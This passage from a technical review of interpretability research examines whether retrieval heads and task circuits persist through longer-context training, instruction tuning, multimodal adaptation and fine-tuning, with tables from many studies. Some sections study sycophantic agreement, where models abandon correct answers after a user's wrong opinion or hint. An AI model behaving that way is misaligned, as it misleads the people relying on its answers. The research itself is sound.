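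## Are retrieval heads still in place after longer-context training, instruction tuning or new kinds of input?

In 2024, Wu and colleagues argued that retrieval heads are "intrinsic" to a base model. They argued that pretraining creates the heads, even in a model that has only seen short texts, and that later training reuses them with minor changes.

Their main evidence is the correlation between the copy scores of all heads in a base model and the scores in its variant. They published this figure for three pairs:

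| Base model | Variant | What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B 80K | Continued pretraining on longer texts | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Instruction tuning | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |

Mixtral is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has several feed-forward blocks instead of one and sends each token to only a few of them. Wu and colleagues presume that Mixtral started from copies of an existing model's feed-forward blocks, which would mean it also inherited that model's attention heads. Models from different families correlated below 0.1, so correlations this high are not a coincidence.

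The study also included an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and a long-context version of Yi 6B, but the correlation matrix covers neither, so the study's evidence on instruction tuning is a single correlation. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues call the statistic a Spearman correlation in one sentence and a Pearson correlation in the next, and the two can differ when most scores are zero.

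The correlation between heads' retrieval scores before and after training doesn't test whether either model needs those heads, and it can miss new ones. Suppose 40 of 1,024 heads score 0.5 both before and after training, five others rise from 0 to 0.3, and the rest stay at zero. The number of retrieval heads has grown by an eighth, but the Pearson correlation is 0.98.

### Counting heads before and after longer-context training

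In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) counted the retrieval heads in models they had trained from scratch. They pretrained nine models of 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, in texts of 4,096 tokens. They then trained them on 8 billion more tokens in texts of 262,144 tokens, with the same proportions of web pages, code and instruction-style text.

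The nine models had three designs, each trained from three random starts. All the designs had the same number of attention parameters, but divided them among many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Only six layers in each model let heads attend to the whole text, so Tokui and colleagues scored only the heads in those layers, using the copy score with a cut-off of 0.1. The table gives averages over each design's three runs.

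| Design | Heads scored | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow heads (128 numbers each) | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| Medium heads (256) | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| Wide heads (512) | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Across all nine models, 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads still passed the cut-off after the longer-context training, and 14 new heads passed it too. The one original head that no longer passed was in a medium-head model, where another head passed instead. The set of retrieval heads sometimes grew a lot, as in one narrow-head model that went from three to nine.

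There is a difficulty in scoring the earlier checkpoints. A model pretrained on short texts does badly on much longer ones, and if it fails to report the needle, no head gets credit for copying it. Tokui and colleagues therefore multiplied the query at position $p$ in these models by

$$\frac{\log(4000 + p)}{\log 4000}$$

This factor is 1 at the start of the text and about 1.5 at position 262,144, so it sharpens attention late in the text without changing the model's weights. They didn't use it after continued pretraining, so the two counts come from different conditions. This difference probably has a limited effect on the counts, because multiplying a query by a positive number can't change which token gets the head's largest attention weight, and the copy score depends on that token alone. The correction can affect the score only indirectly, by changing what later layers receive and what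 the model writes.

The counts are strong evidence that heads keep their scores. But no heads were disabled in these models, so the counts don't show whether the models depended on those heads as much as before.

### Better retrieval with frozen attention matrices

Tokui and colleagues then repeated the longer-context training with $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ frozen in every head. The other 83 percent of the parameters could still change, including the vectors for each token, the feed-forward blocks and some factors that scale queries and keys. The next table gives average scores out of 100 on RULER, the set of long-context tests, for texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

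| Design | Pretrained, with the correction | Attention matrices frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow heads | 29.07 | 29.06 | 31.25 |
| Medium heads | 29.64 | 33.61 | 35.46 |
| Wide heads | 31.54 | 38.89 | 41.21 |

With the heads' own matrices frozen, the score fell by 0.01 points in the narrow-head models but rose by 3.97 in the medium-head models and 7.35 in the wide-head models. Training the matrices as well added only about two points in each design. About three-quarters of the wide-head models' total improvement therefore came without changing those matrices.

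The heads could still behave differently because changes in the rest of the model altered their inputs. In the narrow-head models, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 both in full training and with the matrices frozen, so some heads became retrieval heads without any change to their own four matrices. Across all nine models, 60 of the 65 retrieval heads found after full training also passed the cut-off in the frozen versions. A head's role depends on its input as well as its weights, so "intrinsic" can't mean that the head's matrices alone determine its role.

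The link between head width and improvement is less certain. The −0.01 for narrow heads is the average of a 5.1-point loss, a 7.1-point gain and a 2.0-point loss, while the wide-head models gained 11.0, 9.4 and 1.6 points. The baseline also matters, because training with frozen matrices improved every design by 10 to 16 points over the pretrained models without the correction. Some of that gain may come from sharper attention, which the trainable scaling factors could produce by themselves.

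### A larger model over 200 billion tokens

Eight billion tokens is a short training run by industrial standards. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a run of 200 billion tokens, which doubled the context of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B to 64,000 tokens. Hunyuan-A13B is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. The researchers ranked the heads by copy score at six checkpoints and compared each top-30 list with the one before.

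| Interval, in billions of tokens | Shared heads out of 30 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

Random lists would share about one head. The number of heads scoring above 0.1 rose during training, and so did the average score of the original retrieval heads. Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that longer-context training mainly amplifies them.

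The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so small changes could add up. Six heads left the list of 30 in the first interval and there were seven departures in the other four, so the first and last lists share at least 17 heads. They could share more, because a head that left may have come back. The lists at 20 and 200 billion tokens share at least 23, because only the seven later departures fall between them.

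One or two changes per interval could easily be noise among heads ranked near 30th. The six changes in the first interval are more likely to be real, but the longer texts may not be the only cause, because Liang and colleagues also changed a position-encoding setting that affects how well a query matches keys at different distances.

The model kept improving after its top heads had settled. Needle-test accuracy was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens, but the model's confidence in the correct answers kept rising until about 150 billion. After brief fine-tuning, its score on RULER's question-answering tasks was 68.7 at the start and peaked at 79.4 after 100 billion tokens. The average score of the original retrieval heads had a correlation of 0.90 with this RULER score, but across only six checkpoints, and almost anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with performance.

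*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) tracked the ten heads in another model whose copy scores were above the 0.1 cut-off at the starting checkpoint. Their average score rose rapidly at first, and the number of heads above the cut-off grew from 10 to 13 or 14. Both measures then levelled off while the model kept improving on RULER tests of 32,000 tokens. As in the experiment with frozen matrices, the model could apparently get better at long texts through changes that the copy score doesn't measure.

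### Few tests of instruction tuning

Researchers have compared retrieval heads before and after instruction tuning in very few models. One is Qwen1.5 14B, with a single reported correlation of 0.87. Another is Gemma 3 12B, which Li and colleagues compared with its instruction-tuned version. They used 128 examples from Natural Questions and scored heads by their attention from the question to the relevant passage. Of the 39 top heads in the tuned model, 34 (87 percent) were also top heads in the base model.

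The overlap expected by chance is unusually high here because Li and colleagues considered only the layers in which heads can attend to the whole text. Gemma 3 12B has 8 such layers out of 48, with 128 heads in total. Two random lists of 39 heads, which is 5 percent of the model's 768, would share about 12 if drawn from those 128 and about two if drawn from all 768. The observed overlap of 34 is still far above 12.

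Some of the five differences may be noise among heads near the cut-off. This comparison shows no sign that instruction tuning moved retrieval to a new set of heads.

At least one instruction-tuned model clearly relies on its retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues disabled heads in Mistral 7B Instruct and asked it questions about recent news articles, which it could not answer from memory. The model's F1 score was 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads disabled, compared with 56.7 with 50 random heads disabled. With 100 heads disabled, the scores were 32.3 and 55.4. Wu and colleagues didn't run this test on the base model, and Li and colleagues didn't disable heads in either Gemma model.

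A study of why models agree with users who are wrong comes closest to testing what heads do before and after instruction tuning. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. For example, the right answer might be helium, labelled D in the first version of a question and B in the second. They took each head's output at the last token of the first version, patched it into the model's run on the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards D.

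The heads with large effects were in the later layers, where the model fetches the label of its chosen answer. Nine of the ten strongest were the same before and after tuning. Across all the later heads, the effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.96, and the ten strongest had average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. Because this test intervenes in the model, it is better evidence that the heads' function is unchanged than similar attention scores would be. But the test only involved choosing among four short options, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these heads also copy facts from long texts.

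Instruction tuning had more effect on heads in earlier layers that carry a user's stated opinion than on the answer-fetching heads. To find these opinion heads, Chen and colleagues added a sentence asserting a wrong answer and patched in outputs from a run without it. Seven of the ten strongest heads were the same in the base and tuned models, and the effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.68. The tuned model's ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.116, while the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the increase somewhat. Only the tuned model received its questions in chat format, which may also have contributed. However, the same change of format barely altered the effects of the answer-fetching heads, so tuning seems to have strengthened the opinion heads and had little effect on the answer-fetching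 ones.

Training can also target retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on pairs of better and worse answers, where the worse answers were generated with retrieval heads disabled (40 in Llama and 79 in Qwen). After training, the average copy score rose from 0.017 to 0.020 in Llama and from 0.020 to 0.021 in Qwen. These changes are small for training designed around the heads, though an average can't show whether the original heads grew stronger or new retrieval heads formed.

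### Models trained to reason

There is even less evidence about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues compared the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B with a version for programming. In both, only a few heads retrieved strongly, almost all of them in the second half of the layers. They call the patterns largely consistent, but they don't report how many of these heads are the same in both models. The patterns would look much the same if the models used different heads within those layers.

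The heads of a reasoning model are also hard to score fairly. *From Interpretability to Performance* warns that its scores for Olmo 3 7B Think are not directly comparable with those of other models, because this model writes out its reasoning before answering. For example, the model might write "the text recommends a sandwich" in its reasoning and then repeat "sandwich" in its answer. During the repetition, a head may attend to the reasoning instead of the needle, and its score does not count this even though the head is copying as usual.

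Reasoning training could make retrieval heads more necessary without changing their scores. Wu and colleagues found that disabling these heads in Mistral 7B Instruct hardly affected the model's immediate answers but did significant damage when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3-VL-8B, where disabling retrieval heads lowered average accuracy across four sets of problems by 24.3 points for immediate answers and 38.8 points for step-by-step ones. They suggest that the model has to keep retrieving evidence as it reasons, but point out that a longer answer also gives a damaged model more chances to make mistakes.

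Both experiments changed the prompt but not the training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared models before and after reasoning training, but it studied circuits for mathematics problems, not retrieval heads. The Olmo 3 checkpoints cover every stage of training, so a researcher could test directly whether retrieval heads keep their role by disabling the base model's retrieval heads in each later checkpoint and measuring how much retrieval worsens.

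### Adding images and sound

Companies often build a model that handles images or sound by training an existing language model further. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, the version that accepts images, using the same text questions as for Gemma. The two models' lists of retrieval heads shared 46 of 58 heads, or 79 percent, compared with about three expected by chance, so most of the text retrieval heads stayed in place after the model learned to handle images.

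To see whether the same heads find information in text and images, Li and colleagues hid either a text needle or an image needle in long documents. Across six models, the top heads for the two tasks overlapped by an average of 51 percent. When they replaced the text needle with a picture of the same words, the top heads for finding it overlapped with the original text heads by 79 percent. Which heads were involved therefore depended more on whether the needle consisted of words than on whether it was presented as text or as an image.

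Wang and colleagues extended this to models that accept sound. Their 18 checkpoints included language models, models that also accept images, and eight omni-modal models, which accept text, images, video and sound. On two text retrieval tasks, they correlated the head scores of adapted models with those of the original models. The correlations were strong throughout, and at least 0.97 for the SALMONN family of omni-modal models.

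In each omni-modal model, they also compared the heads that found a six-digit number when a voice read it out with those that found it when it appeared on screen, keeping the rest of the video the same. Between 69 and 83 percent of the top heads were the same in both cases, and the Spearman correlations over all heads were between 0.88 and 0.92. The heads used for spoken digits and those used for natural images were less similar, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the kind of evidence matters more than its form.

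The models also depend on these heads. Disabling the top 5 percent lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3 percent to 0. It also eliminated retrieval of spoken numbers in the other three models tested, and most retrieval of displayed numbers in all four.

However, Wang and colleagues chose which heads to disable by testing the adapted models on sound and video, not by identifying heads in the original language model. The text correlations and the ablations are good but indirect evidence that the original heads still perform retrieval in the omni-modal models.

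Some of these heads also matter for tasks other than finding a number. Wang and colleagues selected the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers, 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B. Disabling them lowered scores on all eight tests of document reading, visual perception and reasoning by more than disabling random heads did, and the difference was statistically significant on four tests in each model. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, the extra loss was 22.3 points in Qwen and 12.2 in SALMONN. Disabling the same number of heads chosen with natural images lowered the score by only 2.5 and 2.2 points more than disabling random heads did. The shared heads may find evidence in all these tasks, or they may do something more general that the models need for almost any difficult question.

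### Training a fixed set of heads

Wang and colleagues also tested whether further training could make a fixed list of heads more useful. They chose 16 retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and used them to find the page of a long document that answers a question. They scored each page by the heads' total attention from the question to that page.

Each training example contained the right page and a misleading page from the same document. Wang and colleagues rescaled the two scores so that the higher one became a fixed number $\gamma$ and the lower one became 0. With $z_+$ for the right page and $z_-$ for the misleading one, the loss was

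$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

If $\gamma$ were 3, the loss would be 0.05 when the right page scored higher and 3.05 when the wrong one did, so training focuses on the mistakes. Training changed the attention matrices through low-rank corrections, but the list of 16 heads stayed the same.

On MMDocIR, a test of document search, the retrieval heads ranked the right page first for 56.45 percent of questions before training and 62.48 percent after. They also became 1.46 points better at finding the right region within a page, although the training data labelled only whole pages. Page search improved by 5.69 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.17 in Gemma 3 12B. Random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B started at 38.00 percent and also improved with training, but remained far behind the retrieval heads.

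The heads chosen before training were still a good choice afterwards. This is weaker evidence that heads keep their roles because the loss directly rewarded those 16 heads for attending to the right page, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Wang and colleagues also didn't search for the best heads again after training, so another set may have become even better.

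## Does a fine-tuned model solve a task with the same circuit as its base model?

Retrieval heads mostly keep their high scores when a model is trained further. A circuit is a harder test of persistence because several groups of heads must keep working together. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit in the base model Llama 7B and looked for it in three fine-tuned versions. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances a model's existing mechanisms rather than replacing them. Later studies of fine-tuning often start from this claim.

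### Seven boxes

Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, with no objects moving between them, and then asked about one box. For example, a prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the", where the right answer is "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time. The description names the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the text and continuing them.

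In the order in which the model uses them, the circuit's four groups are:

1. *Structure readers* (5 heads) work at the first mention of "F" and gather information about the phrase it belongs to.
2. *Position detectors* (20 heads) work at the second "F". They pick up that information and register where in the list the box came.
3. *Position transmitters* (7 heads) carry the position to the last token of the prompt.
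4. *Value fetchers* (40 heads) also work at the last token. They use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it into the answer.

The published lists total 72 heads, but a head that works at two tokens counts twice, so they contain 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

The position seems to be counted in boxes rather than words. Prakash and colleagues replaced the position transmitters' outputs with those from a second prompt and checked whether the model named the object in the matching place. It did so 34 to 38 percent of the time when the second prompt contained irrelevant words or an extra comma, but only 20 percent when that prompt mentioned three additional boxes before the right one.

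### How much of the improvement comes from the old circuit?

Vicuna is Llama fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat is Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic problems with low-rank updates. Prakash and colleagues made the third model, FLoat, by training all of Llama's weights on Goat's arithmetic data. They then ran the 72-head circuit in each model with all other heads disabled.

| Model | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
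|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Goat's faithfulness, for example, is 0.73/0.82, or 0.89. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01, but that baseline is easy to beat because a random set leaves out most of the heads needed at every step.

The old circuit accounts for less than half of Goat's improvement over Llama, despite its faithfulness of 0.89. Goat gained 16 points, but the circuit gained only 7, from 0.66 to 0.73. The other 9 points depend on heads outside the circuit. In FLoat, the circuit gained 6 points and the other heads account for 10. Some of those 6 points may come from feed-forward blocks, which the training also changed and the experiment left running. Vicuna barely improved, so its faithfulness of 0.97 mainly shows that training on conversations left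 the ability as it was.

### A larger circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch. Each circuit had 175 heads, and they describe both as approximate supersets of Llama's circuit.

| Group | Llama | Goat | Shared with Llama | FLoat | Shared with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
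| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

Each larger circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads in their original groups, or 75 percent. Random groups of the same sizes would share about four, so this is strong evidence of continuity. But head 3 in layer 21, which Prakash and colleagues use as their example of a value fetcher in Llama, doesn't appear in FLoat's circuit at all. Goat's value fetcher group lacks 13 of the original value fetchers, five of which are among its position transmitters. Those five may have changed roles or had both roles all along.

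The growth from 72 to 175 heads is hard to interpret. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Before pruning, Prakash and colleagues kept 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each of the other two models, so some of the growth comes from that choice. The additional heads also seem to have been useful before fine-tuning. When they ran Goat's circuit in Llama, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both Llama's own circuit and the whole Llama model. Fine-tuning may therefore have brought fewer new heads into use than the difference in totals implies.

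### Do the groups keep their functions?

In masking tests on Llama, all 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried its position. The structure readers carried none of the three kinds of information tested, so their name is based on where they attend. Prakash and colleagues then patched the same heads in the three fine-tuned models and found the same functions, which is direct evidence that the original heads kept their function as well as their importance. The value fetchers had also become better at retrieving the right object, by about 20 percent in Goat.

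The evidence about the added heads is weaker. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these heads do exactly the same jobs as the old ones. But when they repeated the masking search in the larger circuits, it assigned the group's main function to only 89 of Goat's 175 heads and 95 of FLoat's, compared with 59 of Llama's 72. The search looks for small sets, so it may have left out some heads only because others carried the same information.

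Prakash and colleagues then transplanted outputs from the fine-tuned models, Goat and FLoat, into Llama to see which had improved. Transplanting the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model, and transplanting the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models are better both at passing positions on and at using them to fetch the object.

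However, the value fetchers act last, so transplanting them would have closed the gap even if fine-tuning had only made the position signal clearer. The transplant from Goat also used 56 heads, at most 27 of which belong to Llama's own group of value fetchers, so it doesn't show that the original heads alone could have produced the improvement.

The fine-tuned models also depended less on the value fetchers that the searches found. Disabling all 40 in Llama lowered its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.19. Disabling all 68 in Goat lowered its accuracy to 0.41, half its normal level, and disabling all 68 in FLoat lowered its accuracy to 0.51. Backup heads probably explain the difference, as with head H in the law-firm example.

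### Resolving names in GPT-2

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the task they were studying, using 6,360 sentences like the one about John and Mary. They trained it for between 1 and 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at each stage. The table gives the average margin between the logits of the right and wrong names, which was 3.55 before fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

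| Epochs | Margin of whole model | Margin of its circuit | Part added by new heads | Share of circuit's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

Chhabra and colleagues call this growth "amplification" and trace it to three changes. First, existing heads performed their functions more strongly. For example, head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name, attended less to the wrong one. Second, new heads joined the circuit and performed the same functions as old ones. Third, some backup heads became regular name-copying heads. The direct contribution of head 10 in layer 10, for example, rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. The heads that lower the right name's score also grew stronger.

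New heads mattered most early in training. The circuit kept growing, but by 25 epochs its original heads produced 98 percent of the margin. This is a clearer case of enhancement than the boxes task, where more than half of the improvement depended on heads outside the original circuit.

It is also an easier case. A margin of 3.55 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, so most of the later growth reflects greater confidence. Chhabra and colleagues also measured the margin on the same kind of sentences they used for training, which came from only 15 templates. More general training had much smaller effects. The margin was 5.39 in a version of GPT-2 tuned on instructions, 4.5 in one tuned on mathematics and 3.46 in one tuned on Wikipedia text.

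### Training on wrong answers

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences with the wrong ending. In one set, each sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Fine-tuning had changed what the existing heads did rather than creating a new circuit. The heads that had copied the right name now copied the repeated one, and those that had lowered the right name's score now lowered the repeated name's. Disabling the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name no longer had a significant effect.

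In another dataset, the final name was a random one that hadn't appeared earlier in the sentence. The name-copying heads largely stopped copying, because the steering heads now directed them away from both names. After three epochs, "Mary" was still the top answer to the sentence about John and Mary, but only 0.30 logits ahead of "Elizabeth".

The same heads therefore remained involved, but their effect on the answer changed, and in the first set it reversed. One could say that head 9 in layer 9 still copies a name and has only changed which one, so whether its function persisted depends on how narrowly we define the function. Under either definition, "enhances" is the wrong word, because fine-tuning altered the existing heads in the direction that the data rewarded, which strengthens their old function only if the data reward it.

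Retraining on correct sentences for three to five epochs restored the original behaviour. The new circuits resembled the original, with a few extra heads, and had faithfulness scores of 95 and 96 percent. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. The scores show that the new circuits explain the retrained models well, but they don't measure similarity to the original circuit.

Attention heads gave a different result on a second task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17". GPT-2 normally assigns more probability to later years. When Chhabra and colleagues trained it to give earlier years, most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and the feed-forward blocks began promoting earlier years instead of later ones. The heads returned after three epochs of training on correct years, so comparing only the first and last models would not have shown that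 they had dropped out.

### From two tasks to a general claim

Three findings suggest that fine-tuning enhances a circuit the base model already has: the circuit still accounts for most of the model's performance on the task after fine-tuning, its heads keep their functions, and their outputs improve. To conclude that fine-tuning generally works this way, we also have to assume that the tasks and models are typical, that the result doesn't depend on how well the base model could already do the task, and that searching the base model first doesn't bias us toward finding the same circuit in the fine-tuned one. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models.

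The box task tests only fixed contents, which is a narrow part of keeping track of objects. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) adds putting objects into boxes and taking them out. Putting an object in uses a mechanism similar to Prakash and colleagues' circuit, but removing one relies on a separate tag that suppresses the object as an answer. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) finds a circuit with five groups of heads for swaps. Fine-tuning might preserve the circuit for fixed contents but change these other mechanisms.

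*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) supports the claim with a quite different task, in which models were trained to follow a text that contradicts facts they had memorized. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, preference tuning raised the share of answers that followed the text from 59 to 96 percent on one dataset. Before any training, Gupta and Gupta also computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors when it answered from the text and when it answered from memory. Subtracting this difference from the tuned model's vectors removed much of the improvement, and adding it to the starting model's vectors recovered 35 percent of the improvement without serious side effects. The tuned model was therefore using a signal that existed before training.

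### Newer and larger models

*Circuit Distillation* (2025) reports a box circuit in a Llama 3 model, so the first Llama isn't the only model with one. The circuit scores 0.81 alone, compared with 0.85 for the whole model. The result covers only one model and doesn't include a comparison with that model's base.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models in several recent model families. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from the prompt without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of these changes of answer. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent.

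They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. The resulting model followed hints in chat format about as often as a fully fine-tuned model. Intervening on the eight heads they had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54 to 73 percent of the new model's changes of answer. The two models were tuned separately from the same base but relied on many of the same heads, so they probably inherited those heads from the base.

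The heads' own weights explained little of the change in behaviour, since copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the tuned models barely altered how often the models followed hints. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, reinforcement learning had increased the effect of hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after this stage, in six layers just below the heads that attend to the hinted answer. The swap moved the effect of hints 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Fine-tuning can thus strengthen an existing circuit largely by changing its input, which may also have happened to Goat's value fetchers.

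### Searching each model separately

Testing a base model's circuit in a fine-tuned model can show that the old heads still suffice, but it can't find new ones. Searching each model separately is fairer. Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B one at a time, in the starting model and in each trained model. The eight most important heads in each trained model included at least seven of the starting model's top eight. None of these heads were in the top eight for a task that required answering from memory, so they weren't just heads that matter for every task. But the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that the heads date from pretraining.

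Other searches run separately on each model found much less overlap. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on science questions. The new circuit contained about 52 percent of the original circuit's heads after supervised fine-tuning and 68 percent after reinforcement learning.

These percentages are less informative because the circuits are so large. The original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contains about 265, and a random set of that size would include about 46 percent of the original heads. A random set the size of the 296-head circuit found after reinforcement learning would include about 51 percent. The overlap is therefore barely above chance after supervised fine-tuning but clearly above it after reinforcement learning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues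 also don't report a noise floor, so some of the difference may not come from training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that circuits migrate during fine-tuning. They tracked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through ten epochs of supervised training and compared the effect $I_e$ of every connection $e$ with its effect at the start:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left| I_e^{\text{after}} - I_e^{\text{before}} \right|$$

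Attention heads changed much more than feed-forward blocks. But the distance used to measure these changes also rises when a circuit only gets stronger. If three connections have effects of 4, 2 and 1 and training doubles them all, the distance is 7. It is also 7 if an effect of 3.5 moves from one connection to another. The distance would therefore not distinguish the amplification in GPT-2 from migration.

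Amplification can't explain all of their evidence, because they also report that other components replaced many of the critical ones. In another experiment, they used the starting model's circuit to choose 800 weight matrices important for arithmetic, and trained only those. This worked no better than training 800 random matrices. Choosing the matrices from the circuit found after fine-tuning worked substantially better. The experiment shows that a base model's circuit can be a poor guide to which weights to train. It doesn't show how a model improves, because neither the starting circuit's matrices nor the random ones raised arithmetic accuracy above its initial level.

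### Base models that can already do the task

Most of the base models in these studies could already do their task to some extent before fine-tuning. Llama 7B found the right object 66 percent of the time, GPT-2 strongly favored the right name, and most of the base models that Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested followed hints in plain text. This is partly because researchers can find a circuit for a task only in a model that sometimes succeeds at it. They have therefore tested the claim that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits mainly where it was most likely to hold.

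Fine-tuning seems to change a circuit less when the model is already good at the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues found this pattern, although the change was still large on a pronoun task where initial accuracy was above 85 percent. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that on competition mathematics, about two-thirds of the heads in the original circuit stayed active after a model learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and many new heads became active too.

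## When does fine-tuning change the connections or recruit new heads?

Wang, Hu and colleagues chose arithmetic problems that their main model mostly got wrong. They found that fine-tuning kept most of the components in a circuit but changed many of the connections between them, a different kind of change from the one in the circuits for boxes and names.

### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

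In the main experiments, Pythia 1.4B was trained with low-rank updates on nine sets of problems. Before training, the model solved 46.9 percent of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100, but only 9.9 percent with numbers up to 500. The best standard low-rank runs raised these figures to 97.4 and 69.7 percent. On multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions, accuracy rose from 16–40 percent to 93–99 percent.

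They searched for a circuit in the starting model and at ten later checkpoints, using problems they had kept out of training. The nodes of a circuit are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the edges are the connections between them. They measured how much each changed with

$$\text{change rate} = 100\% \times \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the first circuit, and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are how many changed in each of the $n$ intervals between checkpoints. Suppose a circuit starts with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges. If 10 nodes and 250 edges change in the first interval, and 6 nodes and 150 edges change in the second, the node rate is 8 percent and the edge rate is 20 percent.

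In the three tasks the paper highlights, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B. In Pythia's addition and subtraction circuits, most edge changes were in the middle layers, and most new nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers changed little.

The rate doesn't measure how different the last circuit is from the first. An edge that drops out and later returns counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up as it began.

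It is also unclear what the first circuit was doing. It reproduced more than 70 percent of the starting model's performance by the paper's faithfulness measure. But if a model solves only 9.9 percent of the problems, a faithful circuit mostly explains how it gets them wrong. Some of the change may therefore be a shift from guessing to calculating, rather than a rewiring of an ability the model already had.

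### Would the edges change more anyway?

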